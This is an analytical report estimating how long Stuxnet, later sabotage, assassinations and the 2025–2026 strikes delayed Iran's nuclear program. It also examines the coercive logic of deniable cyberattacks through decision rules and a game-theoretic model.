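Stuxnet's developers could apparently have tried to wreck many more centrifuges at once. Langner concluded in 2010 that they had designed it to work slowly and in small steps, and in 2013 he gave two main reasons why this made sense.

By the time of the attack, Iran could produce IR-1 centrifuges on an industrial scale, and it had thousands more than it was using. Langner therefore thought that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed the program much longer than the slow attack did. The inspectors' count for November 2009 partly supports him. If all 3,936 enriching machines had broken then, Iran would still have had 4,756 others in place, though not all of them were ready to run and some may have been faulty. After a mass failure, the Iranians would also have realized that the cause was something other than bad luck.

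The other reason was that IR-1s broke so often in ordinary use that a moderate increase in breakage would look like poor workmanship. In terms of the delay formula, the attackers accepted destroying fewer machines in the hope that the losses would continue for longer. They seem to have had some success, since ISIS's follow-up described the Iranians as rattled and unlikely to know what was breaking the machines.

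Enrichment at Natanz did not collapse a second time in 2011, though a slow attack should keep doing damage for as long as it stays hidden. At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more than the 984 centrifuges in ISIS's report, and that the next inspection would settle the matter. That inspection, in February 2011, found more cascades enriching than in November 2010. Inspectors counted 35 by mid-May (IAEA 2011), and Iran declared 37 to the IAEA in November 2011 (IAEA 2011).

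However, the machines were working less well. In the year to August 2011, Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce as much enriched uranium as about 4,820 would have produced the year before. It was also feeding in about 13 kilograms of natural uranium for every kilogram of product, although it had designed the process to need ten. Albright and Walrond thought that Stuxnet might have shortened the lives of machines it had not broken. But many of the centrifuges were approaching five years old, the newer section had had problems from the start, and Iran may never have learned to make the parts precisely enough. If Stuxnet was the main cause, it deprived Iran of the equivalent of another 1,000 machines in 2011, but the available data are not enough to separate the causes.

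In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), a longer study than her Belfer Center brief on cyberattacks, Rebecca Slayton compared what the operation cost each side. She concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Precise physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the target and long preparation, whereas the IR-1 was a fairly crude centrifuge that Iran was used to replacing. Slayton also estimated that each side valued what was at stake about a hundred times more highly than what it spent, so cost probably did not weigh much in either side's decisions. Her comparison is therefore more useful for judging who could afford to repeat the operation than for judging whether a few months of delay were worth the price.

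### How much delay the figures allow

The delay to Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium was probably short. From June 2009 until November 2010, the plant ran fewer centrifuges than the 4,920 it was running at the end of May 2009. The shortfall grew during the summer and autumn of 2009, stayed at about a fifth of that number until August 2010, and had almost disappeared by November. Over the whole period, it adds up to slightly less than three months of production by 4,920 centrifuges. The stock fell behind by that much if Stuxnet caused the entire shortfall and the missing centrifuges would have worked as well as the others.

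They might well have worked worse. In 2010 about 3,900 machines made 125 kilograms a month, and in the following year 5,860 made 150, so the 2,000 or so that Iran added contributed only 25 kilograms between them. If the missing machines were equally poor, Iran lost less than 200 kilograms, or about six weeks of production at the rate of 2010. (Six weeks is too low if Stuxnet was the reason the added machines performed badly.)

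Both calculations assume that the plant would otherwise have stayed at its May 2009 size, although it had added almost 1,000 enriching machines in the previous four months. At that pace it would have reached 6,000 machines, its actual size in mid-2011, by October 2009. Compared with that growth, the uranium stockpile fell behind by about six months of production. Six weeks to six months is therefore a reasonable range for the delay to the stockpile, and the Belfer Center's figure of fewer than three months is consistent with the middle of that range. ISIS's statement that Stuxnet did not delay the buildup at all is defensible only if the missing machines were close to useless.

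The plant's expansion was delayed for longer. The number of enriching machines did not pass its May 2009 level until between November 2010 and February 2011, 18 to 21 months later. This is close to the US officials' figure of 18 months to two years and may be the delay they meant, but their figure is right only if Stuxnet caused the whole interruption. The number of enriching machines had begun to fall by August 2009, and ISIS dated the infection of the plant to after that summer. If that is right, something else started the decline, unless the older version of Stuxnet did.

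Iran was also running short of material for centrifuges. Between February and November 2009, it installed about 350 a month. If ISIS was right that Iran could make at most 12,000 to 15,000, it would have used up its supplies within about five to twelve months of that November even without Stuxnet, counting normal replacements. The number of installed machines might therefore have stopped growing during 2010 anyway. The loss of 1,000 machines still made the shortage worse, since that many would normally have broken over about 14 months. This is probably the best argument for ISIS's estimate of a delay of about a year, if the estimate is applied to the centrifuge program and not to the production of enriched uranium.

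Natanz was running more centrifuges by February 2011 than ever before, so the enrichment data do not fit a delay of three to five years. Stuxnet also left intact Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which had reached 2,065 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. In March 2010, weeks after the inspectors found the disconnected cascades, Albright and Walrond estimated that the plant could turn this stock into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb in six months or less.

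## How long explosions, power failures and air strikes delayed Iran

Between July 2020 and June 2021, saboteurs carried out three attacks on the places where Iran assembled its centrifuges, powered them and made their parts. No government formally claimed any of the attacks, though Iran blamed Israel. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in 2026 they hit several nuclear sites again.

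The evidence on these attacks is uneven. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants until June 2025, so outsiders know roughly how much enriched uranium Iran produced. But since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, and two of the three deniable attacks targeted that kind of work.

### The assembly hall, July 2020

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked much of a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, the successors to the IR-1. Iranian officials first called the incident minor. Within days a spokesman for the atomic energy organization conceded that the damage was serious and could slow production of advanced machines in the medium term, and in August he called the explosion sabotage. *The New York Times* quoted an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence official who said that Israel had planted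 a bomb, but Israel did not acknowledge doing so.

Officials familiar with American and Israeli damage assessments told the newspaper that Iran might need up to two years to get back to where it had been. The estimate can't refer to uranium production, because the explosion left the underground cascades running. The explosion instead slowed Iran's expansion, which matters mainly for goals that require many new machines.

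Rebuilding took far longer than two years. In 2020 Ali Akbar Salehi announced a replacement under a mountain near Natanz, which Outlook India's *Trump's Pickaxe Mountain Threat* describes as a site for assembling advanced centrifuges. In August 2026 experts still believed that it was not operating, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Measured by the replacement hall, the delay would be six years and counting. Yet *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that by mid-2025 Iran reportedly had thousands of centrifuges stored away from its main plants, so it must have assembled machines elsewhere in the meantime. The two-year estimate may have been right for a few months' worth of plans or for all of them, but inspectors lost access to the workshops too early to determine which.

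### The power failure, April 2021

On 11 April 2021 the underground plant at Natanz lost electricity. Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that an explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system and Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. Israeli media attributed the attack to Mossad, but Israel's government did not confirm this. A senior Iranian lawmaker said the attack had damaged or destroyed thousands of centrifuges.

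A nine-month repair causes a nine-month delay only if the plant produces nothing until the repair is complete. If, for example, the plant shuts down for one month and then runs at half its old rate for the other eight, it loses five months of production. Natanz was enriching again within weeks, and the inspectors' next quarterly estimate showed Iran's stock of enriched uranium still growing, though more slowly. Iran therefore lost some production, but probably much less than nine months' worth.

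Within a week of the blackout, Iran also began enriching uranium to 60 percent in a smaller plant at the same site. By June 2025 it had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of this material, according to the IAEA. Breakout time consequently became shorter after the attack, even while part of the main plant was out of order. (Whether the attack provoked the higher enrichment is a question about Iran's decisions, and the production figures cannot answer it.)

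### The workshop at Karaj, June 2021

The third attack, on 23 June 2021, targeted a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran. Iranian officials said they had foiled it and that it had done no damage. Press reports said a small drone was used. In September inspectors examined the four surveillance cameras the IAEA had kept there and found one destroyed and another badly damaged. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility.

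According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the workshop resumed limited production in late August, about two months after the attack. The attack delayed enrichment by at most two months, since Iran could keep installing centrifuges as long as it had parts in store. Iran then refused for months to let inspectors replace the cameras, and early in 2022 it moved the work to another site. The attack thus delayed Iran a little and left outsiders knowing less about how many centrifuges it was making.

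### Killing scientists

Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012. Another assassination, in November 2020, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons work. No government acknowledged these killings when they happened. In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists in an open campaign, as Davenport (2025) recounts in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

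In 2012, David Albright expected such killings to do little to slow a program with thousands of specialists. He later told Reuters that the more recent killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, as Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports. He thinks knowledge survives bombing, but practical know-how can be lost with the people who have it. The two judgments are compatible because enrichment employs thousands of people, whereas far fewer knew how to design a warhead, and Israel killed many of those who did at once.

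According to CSIS, US intelligence estimated before June 2025 that Iran needed one to two weeks to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, but at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Because assembly was the slower step, setbacks there were more likely to delay a bomb than setbacks in enrichment.

Israel had already attacked that slower step in October 2024, when its aircraft destroyed a building at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, after signs that Iran had resumed high-explosives research there. Nobody can say confidently how much this or the killings delayed Iran. CSIS says technical estimates handle the loss of knowledge badly, along with paranoia and bureaucratic friction. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped its organized warhead effort in 2003, so it may have had no warhead schedule to delay.

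### The open strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran converted uranium at Isfahan and stored some of its most enriched material there. President Trump announced the American strikes himself. Prime Minister Netanyahu said Israel meant to "eliminate" the nuclear and missile programs.

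By attacking openly, the United States and Israel did things that no saboteur had managed. The United States used its largest conventional bomb against Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain, beyond Israel's reach. Within 12 days the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA assesses that the attacks affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, while 13 others were unaffected.

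In the delay formula, f was close to 1 at the known plants. But the strikes do not seem to have destroyed the enriched uranium. Iran had told the IAEA on the first day that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, took this to mean that Iran had moved it. Vice President Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed the uranium.

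### Why the estimates ran from months to many years

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, completed the first estimate the day after the American strikes, and it leaked within days. It put the setback at only a few months, according to two people familiar with the report (Fortune, 2025). Officials quoted by CNN said the report also found that the stock had survived and that the centrifuges were largely intact. The DIA had low confidence in these findings and expected to revise them.

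Other officials responded with much longer estimates. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said the same of several key facilities. Israel's atomic energy commission estimated "many years", and on 2 July the Pentagon settled on one to two years. Grossi, however, thought Iran could be enriching again in "a matter of months".

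Much of this disagreement disappears once each figure is matched to its endpoint.

| Source | Setback or recovery time | What the estimate appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, leaked | A few months | The program, judged by what had survived underground |
| Grossi, IAEA | A matter of months | Restarting some enrichment |
| Pentagon | One to two years | The program, with no stated endpoint |
| Gabbard and the CIA | Years | Rebuilding the destroyed facilities |
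| Israel's atomic energy commission | Many years | The ability to build weapons |

Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, since Iran does not need to rebuild Fordow to enrich uranium in a new hall with centrifuges it had in storage. CSIS notes that the Israeli commission expected the damage to last if Iran did not regain access to nuclear material, a condition that news reports often dropped. Israeli officials believed the strikes had buried the material at Isfahan and Fordow.

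But some of the disagreement was about facts. Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three sites, which contradicts the leaked DIA finding. He had good reason, because centrifuges are fragile and the bombs were very large. According to Middle East Eye, NBC News reported in July on a later American assessment that only one site was severely damaged and the other two could resume enrichment within months.

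Satellites show craters and collapsed entrances, but any assessment of damage underground "must be speculative", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, whereas US and IAEA analysts may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data. CSIS suggests that Israeli intelligence may also have assumed Iran would abandon the old sites, while American analysts expected it to repair them.

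CSIS estimated breakout time after the strikes in two scenarios. In one, Iran still has its entire stock and some hidden centrifuges. It installs nine cascades in about six weeks and enriches enough for one weapon in another five to ten days, or all of its 60 percent uranium in about 60 days. CSIS rounds this to one to three months. In the other, Iran has lost its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent and has to start from lower levels. It needs six months to a year to rebuild its enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades, and one or two months to enrich. CSIS gives "at least 6–12 months", though the steps add up to between nine and 17 months unless some of them overlap.

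The second scenario returns Iran's stock to its level in November 2020. One could fairly call that a setback of more than four years, but Iran would still be only about a year from enough material for a bomb. Most of the difference between the two figures is due to Iran's centrifuges, which were far better in 2025 than those it relied on in 2020.

### How far the strikes moved the date of a bomb

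A later American estimate is more useful because it gives the time to a complete weapon before and after the attack. Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, Arab News reported in May 2026, citing Reuters' sources. The difference is about six months between the low ends of the two ranges and between the high ends, but it could be anywhere from three to nine months.

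The later figure is easy to mistake for the length of the delay. Reuters wrote that the attack had pushed the timeline back "to up to a year", meaning that Iran would then need up to a year to build a weapon. The same confusion may explain why CSIS associates the leaked DIA report with a weapon in nine months, while other accounts describe a setback of a few months. Adding a few months to the earlier estimate of three to six gives roughly nine.

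On this measure the DIA's much-disputed estimate has held up fairly well, at least as a statement about how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried. But "a few months" understates how long the program has actually been interrupted. In August 2026 satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or retrieved its stored uranium, according to Ynet. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in late October Grossi told the UN Security Council he had no evidence of Iran repairing the damaged facilities. Iran had been adding to its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium before the attack, so it has lost well over a year of production at its known plants.

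The two measures differ because one starts on the day Iran decides to build a bomb and the other on the day of the attack. The first does not shrink while Iran waits, and the estimate was nine months to a year in both the summer of 2025 and May 2026. Only waiting caused by wrecked equipment counts as delay in the strict sense. It is hard to tell from satellite images how much of the waiting is due to wrecked equipment and how much to fear of further strikes or to Iran's own choices.

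### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a wider war that a truce interrupted on 7 April. On 3 March the IAEA saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran reported more attacks on the Natanz site later that month. It also reported several on the Bushehr nuclear power plant site, where satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. A plant at Khondab that produced heavy water, which some reactors need, was severely damaged in late March. Israel also struck a uranium-processing facility.

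These attacks barely changed the American estimate, partly because US forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, and partly because few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the program, pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in sites too deep for American bombs to reach. Hitting a plant that has already stopped working adds little delay, just as breaking spare centrifuges at Natanz added little in 2009.

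Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that the estimates understated the effect, because Iran had lost the air defenses it would need to protect a rush to a bomb. This is a reasonable argument that the attackers could strike again more easily. But losing air defenses does not make a bomb take longer to build, and it helps the attackers only if they detect the rush in time.

The site under the mountain near Natanz had not been hit directly by October 2026, when Trump said the United States might have to "take a shot" at it. Outlook India reports that CSIS examined satellite images in September and found reinforced tunnel entrances and better roads. The images were not enough to confirm or rule out claims that Iran had moved centrifuges there.

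Outside experts give estimates close to the official one. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told reporters that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less". The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran could make weapon-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks if it recovered its stock and had about 100 advanced centrifuges. These estimates don't contradict each other, because the association's covers only making the uranium, not building the bomb.

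### What inspectors can and cannot see

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation. By November 2026 the inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. They visited Bushehr in June and again in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, but inspecting a power reactor reveals little about enrichment.

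The IAEA relies on satellite images and prewar records for everything else. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. That total includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The 60 percent material would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now or where it is, how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether enrichment has stopped.

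The agency believes about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan. Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms is at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, and US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the material there through a narrow access point. The containers are about the size of scuba tanks, so a small crew could move them.

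Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency knows only that the plant is at Isfahan, not whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

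Because inspections were regular during the Stuxnet years, outsiders disagree by only a few months about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. The 2025 strikes did far more damage, but they also ended the inspections that could have measured it. If Iran is running a small plant somewhere, the delay could be much shorter than satellite images suggest.

### Attacks on other countries' programs

Iran is an unusual case. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities. They found that some attacks had delayed the target's program, but that the conditions that made those attacks succeed were unlikely to hold for a program like Iran's.

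This finding is more useful as evidence that delay is possible than as an estimate of how likely it is. Governments have rarely attacked nuclear facilities, so reclassifying one or two cases would change any success rate. Measuring delay also requires judging when each program would have reached its goal without interference, which is difficult even for Natanz, where inspectors counted the centrifuges.

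In an earlier study of the years 1941 to 2000, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking another state's nuclear program when they felt especially threatened by it, for instance because its government was highly autocratic or they had already fought it. Governments that are targeted may therefore be unusually determined to rebuild, so the record may understate how long an attack would delay a less determined government.

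The table compares the attacks on Iran. The delays are judgments from the evidence above, and they refer to different endpoints.

| Attack | Means | Acknowledged by the attacker? | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Malicious software | No | Six weeks to six months for the uranium stock; longer for the plant's expansion | Moderate |
| Killings of scientists, 2010–2012 and 2020 | Assassination | No, when they happened | Unknown; probably little for enrichment | Low |
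| Natanz assembly hall, July 2020 | Explosion | No | Up to two years claimed for advanced centrifuges; little for existing production | Low |
| Natanz power supply, April 2021 | Explosion, according to intelligence officials | No | Nine months claimed; probably less for the uranium stock | Low to moderate |
| Karaj workshop, June 2021 | Small drone, according to press reports | No | At most about two months, if the report of resumed production is right | Low |
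| Parchin, October 2024 | Air strike | Yes | Unknown; the target was weapons research | Low |
| Enrichment plants and scientists, June 2025 | Air strikes and assassination | Yes | Three to nine months added to the time needed for a bomb; over a year of lost production at known plants | Moderate for the plants, low for a bomb |
| Nuclear sites, from February 2026 | Air strikes | Yes | Little or none added to the time needed for a bomb | Moderate |

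## How sabotage could change a decision, and what deniability removes

Sabotage delayed Iran's program without its leaders having to change their minds. To coerce them, it would have had to make stopping look better than continuing. An attacker who denies responsibility has fewer ways to do that.

### What a coercive demand has to convey

A target can comply with a demand only if it knows who is asking, what they want, what will happen if it refuses and what it gets for complying. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, add that the target has to believe that the coercing state has the means and the will to carry out its threat. They think the hardest part may be reassuring the target that the state will not carry out the threat if the target complies.

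| Part of the demand | What the target needs to know | What an unacknowledged attack leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Whose wishes it has to satisfy | The name. The target may guess it but cannot be sure whom to negotiate with. |
| What they demand | What to stop, and how much of it | The terms. The damage suggests that someone objects to the program, but not whether a partial halt would satisfy them. |
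| What follows refusal | How much more harm to expect | Any stated threat. The damage shows what the attacker could do once, not whether it can or will do it again. |
| What compliance earns | That the harm will end | The promise. Nobody can credibly promise to stop something they deny doing. |

The owners of a sabotaged program can be sure that shutting it down will end the sabotage of that program, because nothing will be left to attack. But the owners may fear that an attacker who got into their plant will next attack something else.

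An attacker can also supply the missing parts separately, for example in a private message or through public sanctions, but many don't. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that states often try to coerce their neighbors with cyberattacks while denying responsibility and making no clear demands. They rated the chance of success as low, but expected states to keep trying.

### A rule for carrying on or stopping

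A simple rule shows what sabotage would have to change. The owners carry on if

(1 − d)B − k > S

where d is the chance that sabotage ruins the program, B is the program's value to them, k is the added cost of carrying on, and S is the value of stopping. The rule assumes that the program would certainly succeed if nobody sabotaged it. What matters is what the owners believe these numbers to be, whether or not they are right.

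Suppose B = 100, d = 0.6, k = 10 and S = 0. Carrying on is then worth 40 − 10 = 30, so the owners continue even though they expect sabotage will probably ruin the program. With the other values unchanged, they would stop if k rose above 40, S rose above 30 or d rose above 0.9. The same sabotage would also lead owners to stop a program worth less than 25 to them.

The rule does not include past damage, so broken machines matter only if the owners still have to pay for repairs or if the breakage makes them expect further damage. An attack can also raise B, for instance by convincing a government that it needs a weapon to prevent the next attack. If sabotage raises d from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raises B from 100 to 130, the owners have slightly more reason to continue than before.

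The rule also shows why reassurance matters. Suppose the attacker threatens further harm worth 35, which raises k to 45. Carrying on is now worth −5, so the owners should stop. But if they believe there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker will do the harm even after they comply, stopping is worth −7, and they are better off carrying on.

### The threat of more sabotage

Owners who expect sabotage to continue and succeed may conclude that the program will fail, even if they don't know who is responsible. That conclusion raises d. In the example, though, d would have to exceed 0.9, and a delay of a few months is little reason to think that a program will never reach its goal.

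The attacker can instead threaten harm that makes carrying on more costly, which raises k. For this it usually has to identify itself. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, examined how far the classic theory of coercion applies to cyberattacks. They largely concluded that cyberattacks are less likely to coerce, because they tend not to meet the theory's conditions. (Erica Borghard later published as Erica Lonergan.)

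Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski examined when attackers claim credit, first in War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) and then in a 2018 journal article. Attackers have to prepare a cyberattack in secret, because a target that learns of it in advance can fix the weakness they plan to use. Whether to admit the attack afterwards is a political choice. A state that only wants to steal information or damage equipment does not need the target's cooperation, and it could lose its access by admitting the attack. A state that wants to coerce has more reason to come forward, because it has to convince the target that it can attack again. Since it cannot usefully announce its next attack in detail, it claims a past one as proof.

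The proof may not last. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) points out that a cyber capability loses much or all of its use once the target fixes the flaw it exploits, so a state cannot display it as it can nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan) adds that a state may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate. A state that threatens to repeat its sabotage has the same problems, though less so if it can also use explosives or aircraft.

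The attacker does not have to identify itself publicly. Poznansky and Perkoski note that it can instead leave a signature or tell the victim privately. A public claim also impresses other governments, but a private one lets the target give in without losing face and may spare both sides pressure to escalate. Publicly denied sabotage can therefore still work as a threat if the attacker states its terms privately. Both governments have reasons to keep quiet, so the public record may miss some successes of deniable coercion, although nobody knows how many.

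Some coercion works even when the attacker stays anonymous. In the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace demanded that the company not release *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. Many suspected North Korea, which denied involvement, and the demand partly succeeded. The hackers had already stolen Sony's emails and financial records, so they could prove their threat was real without identifying themselves. Perkoski told UConn Today, in *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, that this kind of blackmail works differently from coercing a state to give up its nuclear weapons program. A government that dismantles a weapons program gives up far more than a studio that withholds a film, and it would want to know who was promising to leave it alone.

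A target might also learn what a nameless attacker wants by trial and error. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, describe a model by Michael Joseph with several possible attackers, none of whom claims responsibility. In the model, coercion works once the target notices that attacks consistently follow a particular behavior. Such learning is plausible when a government does something repeatedly, such as testing missiles. But if a plant runs all year, its owners never see whether shutting it down would end the attacks.

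Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that the difficulty of identifying attackers is exaggerated when the attack is meant to coerce. A coercer wants something from its victim, and the victim can hardly provide it without knowing who is asking. This is a good reason to expect serious coercers to identify themselves to their targets, but not necessarily to anyone else. Most cyberattackers keep quiet in public. *Public Secrets* (2023), a research note on offensive cyber operations, reports that perpetrators used a public strategy in about 20 percent of cases.

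Deniability may also make a government look less determined. Lonergan and Poznansky argue that leaders often choose cyberattacks to avoid the burdens and risks of stronger measures, and that a target who recognizes this has less reason to give in. A target may likewise doubt that an attacker who will not admit to planting a bomb would risk open war.

However, successful coercion takes far more than letting the target know who is responsible. Much of US grand strategy rests on the belief that coercion works, as Borghard (2021) observed in *Strategies of Coercion Are Effective*, which tests that belief. Yet Lonergan and Poznansky cite public American threats that failed against Syria's use of chemical weapons in 2012, Muammar Gadhafi in 2011 and North Korea's nuclear program in 2017, even though each target knew who was threatening it.

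### Making the target doubt itself

Undiscovered sabotage can also discourage a program's owners, because they may blame their own engineers for the failures. One participant in the Stuxnet operation told *The New York Times*, "The intent was that the failures should make them feel they were stupid."

Vićić and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of this effect. An attacker wants a target to abandon a program and can use sanctions, a hidden cyberattack or both. The model has four steps:

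1. Chance determines whether the attacker is highly capable, and can attack cheaply, or less capable, and can attack only at a higher cost. The target does not know which. It gives probability p to the attacker being less capable.
2. The attacker decides whether to launch the hidden attack and whether to threaten sanctions.
3. The target learns of any threat, receives a signal of its program's chance of success, and either gives in or refuses.
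4. If it refuses, the attacker imposes the threatened sanctions, which cost both sides something, and the program succeeds or fails.

The program's true chance of success is q. The signal equals q if there is no attack and q / (1 + γ) if there is one, where γ measures how much the attack distorts the signal. With γ = 1, an attack makes a program with a 40 percent chance of success appear to have a 20 percent chance. The attack does no physical damage in the model, so the true chance stays at 40 percent.

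The target then decides by a version of the earlier rule, with q in place of 1 − d, sanctions as the only added cost k, and nothing to gain from stopping except relief from them. It knows that the signal may be false. Vićić and colleagues study an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy, where both kinds of attacker threaten sanctions but only the highly capable kind attacks. Given a low signal, the target estimates its chance of success as

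p × signal + (1 − p) × (1 + γ) × signal

Suppose the program is worth 100, its true chance of success is 40 percent, and sanctions would cost 30. Carrying on is worth 40 − 30 = 10, so a well-informed target would refuse to stop. A hidden attack then halves the signal to 20 percent. If the target thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the attacker is highly capable, p is 0.8 and the target estimates its chance of success at (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 40) = 24 percent. Carrying on now seems worth 24 − 30 = −6, so the target gives up a program it should have continued.

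The table shows how this changes as the target grows more suspicious, with the same values for the program, the sanctions and γ. If hidden attacks were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30 percent.

| Target's belief that the attacker is highly capable | Under a hidden attack, gives up if its true chance is below | Without an attack, gives up if its true chance is below |
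|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Close to 100 percent | 30 percent | 15 percent |

A hidden attack therefore makes sanctions more effective, but the benefit shrinks as the target grows more suspicious. Once the target is almost certain that the attacker is highly capable, it corrects for the distortion and behaves as if hidden attacks did not exist. The attacker still has to spend resources on them, because if it stopped, the target would keep correcting and would give up only below 15 percent. Less capable attackers are always worse off than if such attacks were impossible, because the target corrects for an attack that never happened. For this reason, Vićić and colleagues warn states against letting others believe they have capabilities they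 lack.

The result depends on several conditions. If stopping would save the target nothing, it never gives in, however poor its prospects seem, because even a small chance of success is better than none. Hidden sabotage alone therefore coerces nobody in this model. The attacker must also openly demand that the target stop, and back the demand with sanctions or some other harm that the target can escape by stopping. Less capable attackers must also find it worthwhile to threaten sanctions, or the threat would reveal that the attacker is highly capable. With the numbers above, 20 percent suspicion, and every chance of success equally likely beforehand, stopping the program would have to be worth more than 24 times what the attacker would lose by imposing sanctions. Governments may well value stopping a nuclear weapon that highly, but they would not value stopping most programs that much. Finally,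 the hidden attack must be worthwhile for highly capable attackers but not for the others. If both kinds attacked, the target would know that its signal was false.

The model also makes the target less suspicious than it should be. Hidden attacks produce low signals, so a low signal is evidence of an attack, but the target does not take this into account. If it did, and every chance of success was equally likely beforehand, a low signal would raise its suspicion from 20 percent to about 33 percent. It would then give up below 45 percent instead of 50, so the effect would be smaller but would still exist.

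Real owners can also investigate by replacing parts, bringing in outside specialists or comparing one plant with another, any of which may reveal the sabotage. In the model, the target is a single decision-maker with one signal, but in practice leaders depend on what their engineers tell them. The engineers have a strong incentive to blame sabotage because it clears them of incompetence. Vićić and colleagues suggest that leaders may then suspect traitors among their own staff, which could disrupt the program even if nobody loses faith in the technology. But this disruption would only delay the program unless it also made the leaders want to stop.

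North Korea may illustrate what happens when a target expects sabotage. Only one of its first eight tests of an intermediate-range missile succeeded, and *The New York Times* reported that Kim Jong-un ordered an investigation into whether the United States was responsible. He also publicly honored his missile scientists, and the program continued. Vićić and colleagues consider this consistent with their model, but acknowledge that experts disagree about whether the United States seriously attempted sabotage. If it did not, North Korea simply kept working on a difficult technology until it improved.

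They also argue that self-doubt is especially useful against programs that their owners value highly, because such owners will put up with almost any cost. This is partly right, since halving the apparent chance of success removes more value from a program worth 1,000 than from one worth 100, but it also leaves more. In the example, the target would still value its chances at 240, so sanctions costing 30 would be far too small to stop it.

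### Time for other pressure to work

Sabotage can also contribute to a decision indirectly, by delaying the program until other pressure on its owners becomes strong enough. According to *The New York Times*, as quoted by Vićić and colleagues, President Obama told aides that if the cyber campaign against Iran failed, "there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy" to work. He feared that Israel might attack first and start a wider war. The delay was therefore meant to restrain Israel as well as to allow time to put pressure on Iran.

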